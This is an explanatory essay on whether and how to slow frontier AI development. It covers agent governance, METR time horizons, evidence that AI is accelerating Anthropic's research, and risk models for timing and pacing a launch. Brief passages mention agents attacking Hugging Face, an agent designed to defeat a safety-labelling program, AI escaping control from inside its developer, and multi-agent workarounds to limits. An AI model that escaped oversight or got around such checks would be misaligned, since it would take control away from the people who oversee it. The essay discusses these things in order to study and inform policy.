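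Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Of the people more familiar with it, 29% expected AI to remain a tool, compared with 41% of the others. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so the worry may come before the familiarity. Respondents also read a short passage during the survey, in most cases a warning about technology, and their opinions hardly changed. A few minutes of reading may be too little to change anyone's mind.

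The sample was small and included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. People with an interest in AI safety may also have been more likely to reply. The survey is reasonable evidence that beliefs about agency, risk and pace are correlated, but it cannot show which belief produces the others.

### Could governments slow agents and speed up everything else?

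If most of the danger of losing control of AI comes from agency, governments could let different kinds of AI advance at different speeds. A government could fund systems that forecast storms or predict which drugs will work, while limiting how long an agent may run without supervision. It could also treat narrow agents more leniently. A self-driving car acts on its own, but a system that can only drive is unlikely to take over a country.

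Faster progress on non-agentic tools would still bring some dangers closer, because the tools could help someone make a weapon or help researchers build agents. Bengio and colleagues list research into superintelligence as a use for Scientist AI, though they see it as a safer way to do that research. But if a tool has to check the agents, it needs to be ready before they are, which is a reason to speed up the tool and hold back the agents.

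Any such policy needs a line between the two. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose grades of autonomy, adapted from the six levels that engineers use for self-driving cars, so that stricter rules can apply to more autonomous systems. A regulator could also limit hours of unsupervised work, spending or access to other computers. Like speed limits on roads, these limits could be useful even though the exact numbers would be somewhat arbitrary.

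Companies might get around a limit on single agents by using many of them. Twelve agents that each work for an hour and pass on their notes can do much the same work as one agent running for twelve hours. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, lists coordination with other agents as an attribute of agentic AI. The limit would therefore have to cover the whole group of agents, and the company might not know how large that group is. OpenAI, for example, had meant to keep the Hugging Face agents apart.

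Testing agents one by one has limits too. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no program can correctly label every agent as safe or unsafe. For any labeling program, someone could build an agent that runs the program on itself, then behaves dangerously if labeled "safe" and harmlessly if labeled "unsafe", so the label is wrong either way.

Regulators can still limit the danger without judging every agent correctly. They could refuse any agent whose developer has not shown it to be safe, though this would also exclude some harmless ones. They could also restrict which systems an agent can access. For example, an agent with no access to a bank's computers cannot empty the bank's accounts, regardless of how the agent is labelled.

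Limits on turning a tool into an agent would be the hardest to enforce, since the hotel's program might be only a few dozen lines long. As with misuse, a company can stop this on its own servers but not once people have downloaded the model. To slow agents alone, a government would therefore have to restrict the release of the most capable tools as well, or focus on how companies train their models. A model not trained for long tasks will probably make a clumsy agent, and a large training run is much easier to find than a short program on someone's laptop.

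## What follows if AI capabilities plateau, and what if they do not?

If AI stops improving before it becomes dangerous, companies can build it as fast as they like without losing control of it. This is the technical plateau, one of Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's survival stories. But progress might also stop after AI has become dangerous, just as ordinary cars stopped getting much faster decades ago but still go fast enough to kill people.

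There are three cases to consider.

- Low plateau: growth halts below the dangerous level. Pushing ahead carries no risk of losing control, though people could still misuse the technology.
- High plateau: growth halts above the dangerous level. People have to control systems that could defeat them, but they need methods for one level of capability, not for a new one every few months.
- No plateau: growth continues past the dangerous level, and safety research has to keep up with each new generation.

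A plateau makes rapid progress safe in this respect only if it falls below the dangerous level, and nobody knows exactly where that level is. Someone could correctly predict that AI will stall in 2029 without knowing whether it will stall above or below it. The level can also change, because the same model becomes more dangerous as companies connect it to more bank accounts and power grids, and less dangerous as engineers fix the flaws it could exploit. Models may also keep getting cheaper to run after their abilities stop growing, so that people run a million copies where they once ran a thousand.

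### How fast have capabilities grown?

The best-known measure is METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that an AI model completes half the time. METR measures a task's length by recording how long skilled people take to do it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives these approximate figures.

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
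| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR once estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, meaning they grew about 3.3-fold a year. *Time Horizon 1.1*, its 2026 update, pointed to much faster recent growth, closer to tenfold a year according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*. The post predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly increasing the computing power they use for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, but they cannot keep raising its share of their total computing power once that share is large.

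The latest figures are also the least certain. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could not determine the limit of its ability and estimated 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. In May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours, the most METR could then measure, and METR again warned that the result was noisy, as Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported.

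In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that a computer can score all of METR's tasks, that none requires working with others, and that few carry a severe penalty for mistakes. He also thinks METR timed too few people, from too narrow a group. These criticisms make it unsafe to conclude that a model with a 12-hour horizon can do whatever an employee does in 12 hours. They do less to undermine the trend, because later models did far better on much the same kind of task.

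The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score, so it does not rely on one kind of task. Its publisher, the research group Epoch AI, also tested four measures of capability for acceleration. It fitted several curves to past results, including a straight line and one that bends upwards, and checked which best predicted results it had held back. Its paper *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures. The cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The think tank IFP notes that as of August 2026 Epoch's testing showed no recent speed-up. Both findings could be right if reasoning models raised the rate of growth in late 2024 and the rate has held steady since.

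These measures differ on whether growth is steady or accelerating, but none shows a plateau. They also cannot show how far AI is from the dangerous level, because nobody knows how many hours or index points that level corresponds to.

### Why growth might stop

LeCun has long argued that language models are the wrong kind of system for reaching human-level intelligence because they learn mainly from text. A child learns how the world works by watching and handling things, and after knocking over a few cups can predict what will happen to the next one. LeCun thinks AI needs a similar ability to model the world and plan within it.

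If LeCun is right, AI might stall for a while, but not necessarily for good. He is trying to build the kind of system he thinks will work. Toner compares AI research to exploring a tree, in which language models may be on a good branch or researchers may have to go back and try another. Going back could take years, but a company could then find a branch that goes further. In May 2025 she listed several unsolved problems with the current branch: models invented facts, often failed to detect their own errors, and could not learn from months of work as an employee does. She also noted that the progress of the previous 10 to 15 years had come from many small and medium-sized improvements, so researchers might get a long way without a major breakthrough.

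Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, thinks their main weakness is unreliability. His *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written after the Mythos result, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that METR's graph covers only software. Small failure rates matter in long jobs. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time, and cannot correct its mistakes, will complete a 20-step job about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Marcus also suspects that much of the recent progress came from attaching conventional programs to the models, such as tools that run and check code. If so, progress may be slower in work that no program can check.

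Unreliability limits AI's usefulness to customers more than it limits the harm AI can do. A company won't let an AI run its payroll if it fails one month in ten, but a hacking agent that fails nine times in ten can try again. Failed attempts had little consequence for the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Evidence from real workplaces partly supports Marcus. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in practice than METR's tests would suggest, and that the gap is widening. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than the forecasts he examined had predicted. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that simply extrapolate from test results. It is weaker evidence for a plateau, because task length was still growing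 and Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic.

Hardware may limit growth even if the methods keep working. A company that tripled the computing power behind its largest model every year would need 3⁵ = 243 times as much after five years. Better chips would provide some of the increase, but the rest would require more chip factories and power stations, which take years to build. Such shortages would probably slow AI progress rather than halt it, because researchers can find ways to get more out of the hardware they have. IFP mentions two other possible limits: companies may run short of useful training data, and skill at problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, may not carry over to messier work.

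### What self-improvement needs to keep going

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, could overcome some of these limits. But each advance may be harder to find than the last, so progress accelerates only if AI speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty slows it down.

Suppose a company takes 12 months to build a new generation of AI. That generation doubles the speed of the company's research, but the next one takes 1.5 times as much work. It will arrive after

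12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months,

and if the pattern continues, the one after that will take less than seven. If each generation instead took three times as much work as the last, the gaps would lengthen to 18 months and then 27. AI would still be improving AI, but more and more slowly.

Researchers also need computers for their experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

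rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If AI doubles the labour but the company gets no more computers, discovery speeds up by a factor of only √2, or about 1.4. In the example above, the next generation would take 12 × 1.5 / 1.41 = 12.7 months, so the process would slow down. Two people can therefore agree that AI can do excellent research and still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will follow, because one of them thinks the need to run experiments will limit the pace of progress.

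The quality of the research also matters, because a laboratory that writes code quickly but has no good ideas would mostly produce failed experiments faster. IFP distinguishes software engineering, in which AI writes the code for an experiment, from "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. AI is improving quickly at the engineering, but the evidence on taste is less clear.

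### Has self-improvement begun?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI speeding up AI progress. Cotra explains that Anthropic reaches it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, or when Anthropic expects it to be. AI must also be a plausible cause of the increase. In August 2026 Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold, as Rodriguez recalls in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement).

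METR then spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which includes unreleased models. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to the findings quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR was confident that faster growth in training hardware was not the cause. It tentatively estimated that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

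The doubling is much less certain than the headlines suggested. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic may therefore have sped up more than the industry as a whole. METR also cautions that the results may understate Anthropic's earlier progress and so exaggerate the change (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

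Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argued that publishing it could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That concern is sensible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

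On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the two statements are compatible because the second relied on the overall rate of progress and on what Anthropic expected from future models.

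Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Suppose better hardware and better methods each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. For the total to double to four units while hardware still contributes one, methods must contribute three. Under her economic model, tripling the rate of discovery with the same computers takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. She raises this to roughly ten because the easiest discoveries were made first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive.

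The agreement between the two figures is weaker evidence than it seems. Cotra says that the true number could be much higher or lower, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because such surveys rarely get well-calibrated answers. Still, the estimates have risen a lot since the informal conversations that Toner described in 2025, in which senior researchers put their gain from AI at between 2% and 30%.

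Other evidence suggests that AI still needs people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (July 2026) describes a test in which METR asked six AI models to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Each model could spend up to $10,000 a run, but the best two improved on the record by only about 1% and 1.5%. The models were better value than a human researcher on small budgets, but none kept that advantage beyond about $3,300. The task was hard because the volunteers had already made 82 improvements, and Anthropic has stronger models than the ones METR tested. Still, the result suggests that AI adds more working with people than working alone, as Anthropic's staff also told METR. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, reports that Amodei wrote in late November that AI still could not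 produce the next generation by itself but might soon manage it.

Limited self-improvement has therefore probably begun in at least one company. It is still unclear whether it can sustain itself. METR saw no significant shortage of data, computing power or new methods that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it changed its mind about the possible limits several times during the study and was not confident in its answer.

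### When do experts expect AGI?

Forecasts vary partly because people are predicting different events. A company could automate its research before it had AGI, since an AI might design better models without being able to do an accountant's job. According to IFP, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI will fully automate their research by 2028, while a simple model by METR suggests that AI will be able to do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, extended Anthropic's internal figures and got near-full automation by the end of 2027. Cotra found that extending the current acceleration would produce superintelligence within a year, though she calls this extrapolation naive.

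Forecasters have erred in both directions. Naam's data suggest that those who extended METR's graph expected too much of AI in ordinary work. Mowshowitz recalls that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's central estimate. It would be unwise to choose a pace for AI development based on any single forecast date.

### Could AI become more capable without becoming more powerful?

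Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will transform the world within a few years, but their argument does not depend on capabilities plateauing. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they accept that AI may keep improving but deny that a more capable system automatically has more power. Kalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology* summarises the argument and a May 2025 debate about it between Kapoor and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* forecast.

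Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of a technology from its spread. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, partly because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize work to use it. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic AI also has to test it, train its doctors, connect it to patient records and settle who is liable for its mistakes. Each step takes time and gives people a chance to notice problems. The power of an AI depends on what institutions let it do, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into rules, incentives and resilience than into aligning an imagined superintelligence.

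Lifland finds this future plausible but unlikely. He expects AI to become a remote worker that is far faster than a person, so companies that adopt it will beat those that wait. In *AI 2027*, the United States and China also set up special economic zones with fewer rules because each fears falling behind. Kapoor expects people to keep an important role checking AI's work, but Lifland thinks AI will soon do this better than people can.

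Faster, Please argues that a record on METR's tests will not by itself persuade companies to hand over important work to AI. But Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eight times a year. Spending on AI is evidently growing quickly, though customers may be using it for drafts and code while still making the decisions themselves.

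The argument is strong for hospitals and courts but weaker for AI companies, which use their best models before anyone else does and don't have to wait for a cautious customer to give those models important work. OpenAI had never intended to release the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. If an AI could escape human control from inside the company that built it, slow adoption elsewhere would give people little protection. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that such an AI would still have to turn its abilities into power despite locks, laws and suspicious people. How hard that would be depends on how far its abilities exceed people's, and therefore on where AI capabilities plateau, if they do.

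### Is restraint a cheap precaution?

Some people favour holding back the most advanced AI systems because they are unsure whether progress will plateau. If AI is about to stall at a harmless level, they argue, little would be lost, because those systems would hardly have improved anyway. If it isn't, restraint could prevent a catastrophe. Someone who thinks a plateau is likely could therefore still support restraint, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down.

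The argument for restraint depends on how much would be lost if restraint proved unnecessary. Suppose restraint would bring a net loss of 1 unit if a low plateau was coming anyway, and a net gain of 20 units if it was not. Restraint is then worthwhile if the chance of no low plateau is above 1/(1 + 20), or about 5%. If the loss from unnecessary restraint is 10 units, the chance has to be above 10/(10 + 20), or about 33%. Most people who expect a plateau would accept restraint in the first case, but many would reject it in the second.

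Restraint in developing AI sacrifices little only if the plateau is close. AI might advance a long way before it stalls and still never become dangerous. For example, a system that stalled at the level of a brilliant chemist might find many useful drugs without being able to take control from anyone. Restraint would then delay those drugs without making anyone safer.

Opponents also doubt that rules would affect only the most advanced systems. A limit on computing power might cover a weather model, and a small company might need lawyers to prove that its translation program was exempt. Rules can also outlast the reason for them. Officials whose jobs depend on a licensing system will seldom say that it is unnecessary, and large companies may come to like a rule that keeps out smaller rivals.

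IFP tries to limit the downsides of restraint by making it conditional. Governments would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too dangerous, and act only if companies began that research. They would then encourage companies to move staff and computers to safety research or to useful applications of existing AI. If AI plateaued first, the rule would never take effect, and society would have paid only for the monitoring. IFP also wants early measures to be useful even if the risks prove low, and it warns against creating a regulator that others could misuse. It adds that doing nothing is risky too, since a frightened public might demand a cruder measure after an accident, such as a ban on new data centres.

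This answers much of the objection about cost. Expiry dates would help keep rules from outlasting their purpose, but a rule could then lapse during a temporary stall, just before growth resumed. Conditional rules, however, work only if someone notices in time that a company has crossed the line. METR published its estimate about a year after the acceleration at Anthropic seems to have begun. If self-improvement takes hold, a government that waits for this kind of proof may learn of the danger several generations of AI too late.

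## When does a delay lower the chance of catastrophe?

Slowing AI down leaves people exposed to other dangers for longer, so a delay can raise the total risk instead of lowering it. The outcome depends on both state risk, which builds up the longer people stay in a given condition, and transition risk, which comes with moving to a new condition, however long the move takes. Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in *Superintelligence*, where he called transition risk "step risk".

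Suppose a family's house has faulty wiring. Each month there is a small chance of a fire, which is a state risk. Replacing the wiring carries a transition risk, because the electrician might make a dangerous mistake. If the family puts the job off for a year, they face another year of fire risk, and the electrician is no less likely to make the mistake. Waiting makes them safer only if they use the year to make the job safer, for example by finding a better electrician.

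With AI, state risk has two sources. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics threaten humanity whether or not anyone builds better AI, and a safe superintelligence might help prevent them. AI systems already in use are also dangerous for as long as they run. The transition risk is that a company trains a stronger system, whose properties nobody yet knows, and loses control of it. A slowdown prolongs the state risk, and it reduces the transition risk only if people use the extra time to make the next system safer.

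### How long is it worth waiting?

Damon Binder proposed a simple rule in 2021 for when a delay lowers the chance of catastrophe. The economist Li Gan later used a more detailed version in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). So did Bostrom, in a 2026 paper that also counts what people alive today would lose by waiting.

In Binder's model, people choose when to launch a superintelligence. If it is aligned, humanity is safe from then on, and if not, humanity is destroyed. The only aim is to maximize the chance of the good outcome. The model uses three quantities.

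- m is the chance per year that something else destroys humanity first.
- p(t) is the chance that a launch at time t ends in catastrophe.
- S(t) is the chance that humanity survives until time t.

The chance of a good outcome from a launch at time t is the chance of surviving until then multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well:

W(t) = S(t) × (1 − p(t))

Since S shrinks at the rate m, its derivative is S′ = −mS, and the derivative of W is

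W′(t) = S(t) × [−p′(t) − m(1 − p(t))].

Waiting improves the odds as long as the expression in square brackets is positive, which means

−p′(t) / (1 − p(t)) > m.

People should wait as long as safety research raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion each year than background risk lowers it.

An invented example shows how the rule works. Let the risk from AI start at 10% and fall by a fifth each year, while other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects). A steady fall of a fifth a year means that p shrinks at a continuous rate of 0.223, so the rule tells people to launch when

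0.223 × p / (1 − p) = 0.001,

which gives p = 0.45%. The risk takes about 14 years to fall that far. The table shows this case and two others that also start at 10%. In all three, an immediate launch would have a 90% chance of going well.

| Background risk per year | Yearly fall in AI risk | Best wait | AI risk at launch | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | One fifth | 14 years | 0.45% | 98.2% |
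| 1% | One fifth | 4 years | 4.3% | 92.1% |
| 0.1% | One hundredth | 10 years | 9.0% | 90.1% |

In the first case, most of the benefit of waiting comes early. Waiting five years would raise the chance of a good outcome to 96.2%. In the last case, safety research achieves so little that waiting ten years would barely improve that chance.

People who disagree about the background risk will therefore disagree about how long to wait, even if they agree about AI. Little of that risk comes from nature. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural disasters have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in a given year. Most of the remaining risk comes from technologies, such as nuclear weapons, that people have had for less than a century. That record is too short to show whether the background risk is closer to 0.1% or 1%.

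The disagreement matters less for short delays. With a background risk of 0.1%, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers AI risk from 10% to below about 9.9%. Even with a background risk of 1%, the delay only has to lower AI risk to below about 9.1%.

A government might also judge the background risk by threats to itself rather than to humanity. If it fears a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed in a war, it might launch once the risk from AI falls to 4.3%, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until it falls to 0.45%. A new method that cut the risk from 10% to 4% overnight could then lead this government to launch at once, years earlier than is good for everyone else.

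The rule is incomplete because it depends only on how fast the risk is falling now. If researchers make no progress for five years and then have a breakthrough, people who follow the rule will launch before the breakthrough. The rule is also based on a single launch, but in practice companies build a series of systems, and each may be dangerous while its successor is in development.

### Can faster progress be safer?

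Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the best-known case that it can. They start with a world in which the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. Total risk is then the yearly risk at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels:

total risk = ∫ δ(A) × (dA/dt)⁻¹ dA

If the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology, doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at each level, and so halves the sum of the yearly risks. *AI acceleration*, from Faster, Please!, compares two hypothetical ten-step paths to safe AI, one taking 20 years and the other five. If the risk were 1% a year throughout, the slow path would carry about an 18% chance of disaster and the fast path about 5%.

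In this model, if progress stopped permanently while the risk of catastrophe was 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 63% chance of destroying itself within a thousand years, and the chance would keep growing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that returning to the technology of 1924 might make the world safer at first, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

All this assumes that technology eventually makes the world safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason for expecting this is that richer societies will pay more for safety. A family that can barely afford food will accept a dangerous job, while a rich one will give up some income to avoid it. In their model

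δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1.

Here δ̄ is a constant, and x is the share of possible consumption that society takes, having given up the rest to reduce risk. If α is 1 and β is 2, for example, doubling technology and halving x leaves consumption unchanged (2 × ½ = 1) but halves the risk (2 × ¼ = ½). Poor societies will not make this trade, so risk rises at first. It falls once people are rich enough to care more about surviving than about consuming more. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have found a similar pattern in pollution.

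The conclusion of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* has become more careful over time. Aschenbrenner's original 2019 draft already warned that catastrophe might be unavoidable if growth added a lot of risk and research brought rapidly diminishing returns. The 2024 version concluded that concern for humanity's survival should typically favour faster technological development. The December 2025 revision claimed only that the safest growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". Gan uses a January 2026 version for its separate treatment of state and transition risk.

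Faster, Please! suggests that slowing AI may be the biggest risk. That does not follow, because the safest rate of progress could be above zero but below today's, and a pause of a year or two is very different from a permanent halt. The argument also relies on assumptions that may not hold for AI.

One is that everything speeds up together, including the technologies that keep people safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample themselves. They suppose that safety measures improve with the calendar, so that the yearly risk is

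δ = A / (1 + t)².

If technology grows slowly enough, for example as the square root of 1 + t, where t is time, the risks add up to a finite total and humanity may survive. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, they add up without limit and disaster is certain. AI could resemble the second case if capabilities advance quickly while treaties and slow experiments take as long as ever.

Another assumption is that the danger comes from time spent at each level. If each new system carries a fixed risk when a company first builds it, reaching that system sooner doesn't change the risk. Speed could also make the transition more dangerous, because rushed developers skip checks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept in their December 2025 version that faster growth adds transition risk if the danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*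 (2026).

The best speed is then somewhere in the middle. As an illustration, let background dangers add 0.1% a year and let the yearly transition risk be 0.4% × v², where v is the number of steps taken each year. Ten steps take 10/v years, so the total risk is roughly

10 × (0.1%/v + 0.4% × v).

The total is 8.5% at two steps a year. It falls to its minimum of 4% at one step every two years, then rises to 10.4% at one step every ten years. Someone who wants to go slower than today and someone who warns against stopping could therefore both be right.

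The wealth argument also assumes that somebody will spend the money on safety. In a 2019 online discussion of the draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that the link between wealth and safety was meant for an economy that humans still run. If AI ran the economy, the AI's values might have become fixed before anyone realised that growth was adding to the danger, and it might then do too little to reduce that danger. The wealth argument is therefore weakest for loss of control, because people would no longer be making these choices.

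### Four ways to pace the frontier

Advocates of pacing have to say what companies should do with the extra time. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting organisation run by Daniel Kokotajlo, set out four options for the US government in *How to pace the US frontier*.

| Option | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | They can stockpile training data and make their methods more efficient in the meantime |
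| Minimum shares of computing power | At least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research | Safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research |
| A lag on AI that does AI research | Companies may only use models that they finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors have to recognise when a model is helping with AI research |
| A limit on risk | No company may create more than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month | Somebody has to estimate the risk |

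The AI Futures Project suggests starting with the pause because it is the easiest to enforce, then moving to minimum shares or a lag, and finally to a limit on risk. To address the difficulty with minimum shares, it proposes making companies publish nearly all the work that counts as safety research. A company that secretly used its safety allowance to improve its models would then be paying for research that its competitors could read.

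Even people who doubt recursive self-improvement may accept the lag, because if AI contributes little to AI research, a rule against using the newest models for that research will hardly slow anyone down. Anthropic said it would try a very short lag of 14 days.

The AI Futures Project likes a limit on risk best, because it rewards companies for being safer, not just slower. A company could keep to the limit by choosing a design whose reasoning people can read, or by withdrawing a model that misbehaved. But the AI Futures Project admits that companies would press the assessors for favourable estimates, and that a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. It also calls a risk of 1% a month enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours.

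### Safety research first, development after

Gan used a mathematical model to work out what such rules would achieve. At full speed, a company in the model uses 45% of its computing power to serve customers, 50% to make AI more capable and 5% to make it safer. Total computing power doubles every six months.

The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outdoes top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Following the AI Futures Project's worked example, Gan assumes that this takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control. The monthly risk at any moment is

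λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S).

F is the capability of the best model, and Ḟ is how fast it is rising. State risk is h(F), and transition risk is k(F) × Ḟ. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both risks. Moving more slowly lowers the transition risk per month but adds more months, so the total transition risk stays the same unless S has grown. Three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months.

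Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both to cap the monthly risk and to let no stage of development arrive more than 12 months late, since a foreign rival might take the lead after a longer delay. He sets the cap at about 1.6% for each of three companies, or 4.9% in total.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would carry about 57 times the permitted risk from its operation alone. The risk would have to be halved nearly six times to get under the ceiling. In Gan's central case, a company that devoted all its computing power to safety would need about three months for each halving, or about 17 months in total. It has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 of permitted delay. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as in the central case, no policy could meet both the risk ceiling and the limit on delay.

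One way to use a delay is to do safety research first. For 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety and does not advance its models. It then carries out the development it would have done at full speed, exactly a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so the same development takes 12.5% of the total instead of 50%, and the other 87.5% continues to go to safety.

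Both promises hold under this plan if safety research is at least 69% as productive as in the central case. At 69%, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the central case. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have got from AI over five years. The loss is concentrated in the first two and a half years, when they get nothing.

If a regulator could be sure that safety research was as productive as in the central case, it could choose a plan that gives up less value. The company would spend seven and a half months on safety alone, then serve customers while it developed new models. This plan also leaves an 8% risk, but it gives up only 4.1% of the five-year value. Better evidence about safety research would therefore benefit customers considerably.

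These are large reductions in risk for a modest sacrifice, but the figures are based on one group's judgements. The AI Futures Project offered its numbers as an example and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5% to 10%.

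More seriously, nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the risk. Gan's central figure is that a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later risk. He derived it from the AI Futures Project's guess that a limit on risk could lower it from 75% to about 40%. The 8% result depends on that guess being roughly right, so it isn't evidence that safety research works.

The model also leaves out how the company would pay for this plan. It assumes that the company doubles its computing power every six months, which a company could not normally afford while earning nothing from customers for two and a half years. A government might cover the cost, or investors might if they were confident that the company would complete the plan. Otherwise the company would have fewer computers than the model assumes, and development would take more than the planned 12.5% of them.

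A monthly ceiling can also be less strict than it sounds. If the risk stayed at Gan's ceiling for the full 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly more than at full speed. His plans are much safer only because their monthly risk stays well below the ceiling most of the time.

### What if safety research achieves little?

Slowing down can increase the risk if the extra time produces no safety knowledge. Gan calculates that minimum shares of computing power would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a lag on the models used for research would raise it by 16.8 points. Both rules lengthen the time the world spends with models that are already dangerous, and the lag adds most of its time near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

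In the model, pausing for a year at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if the company learns nothing, because it has more computers when it resumes and so spends less time at the dangerous levels that follow. But this depends on transition risk rising only in proportion to speed. If moving twice as fast is more than twice as dangerous, the rush after the pause could add more risk than the pause removed. This is the usual worry about an overhang, the unused hardware and methods that build up during a pause and allow a sudden jump when it ends.

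A regulator choosing between the rules also has to decide whether disappointing safety research should lead to more risk or more delay. Minimum shares fix the dates in advance, so weak research raises the risk, whereas a ceiling fixes the risk and lengthens the delay instead. In Gan's model, the ceiling leads to a delay of 12 months in the central case, 25 months if research is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

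Gan and the AI Futures Project partly disagree about when to slow down. The AI Futures Project thinks delay helps most late in the takeoff, when the danger is greatest and smarter AI can help with alignment. Its members all want aggressive pacing by the time AI fully automates coding, but are divided on whether to start now. In Gan's central case, a 12-month pause does the most good at the start, because the early models are not very dangerous to keep and what researchers learn from them makes every later model safer. Moving computing power from capability research to safety during that pause cuts the risk from 75% to 15%.

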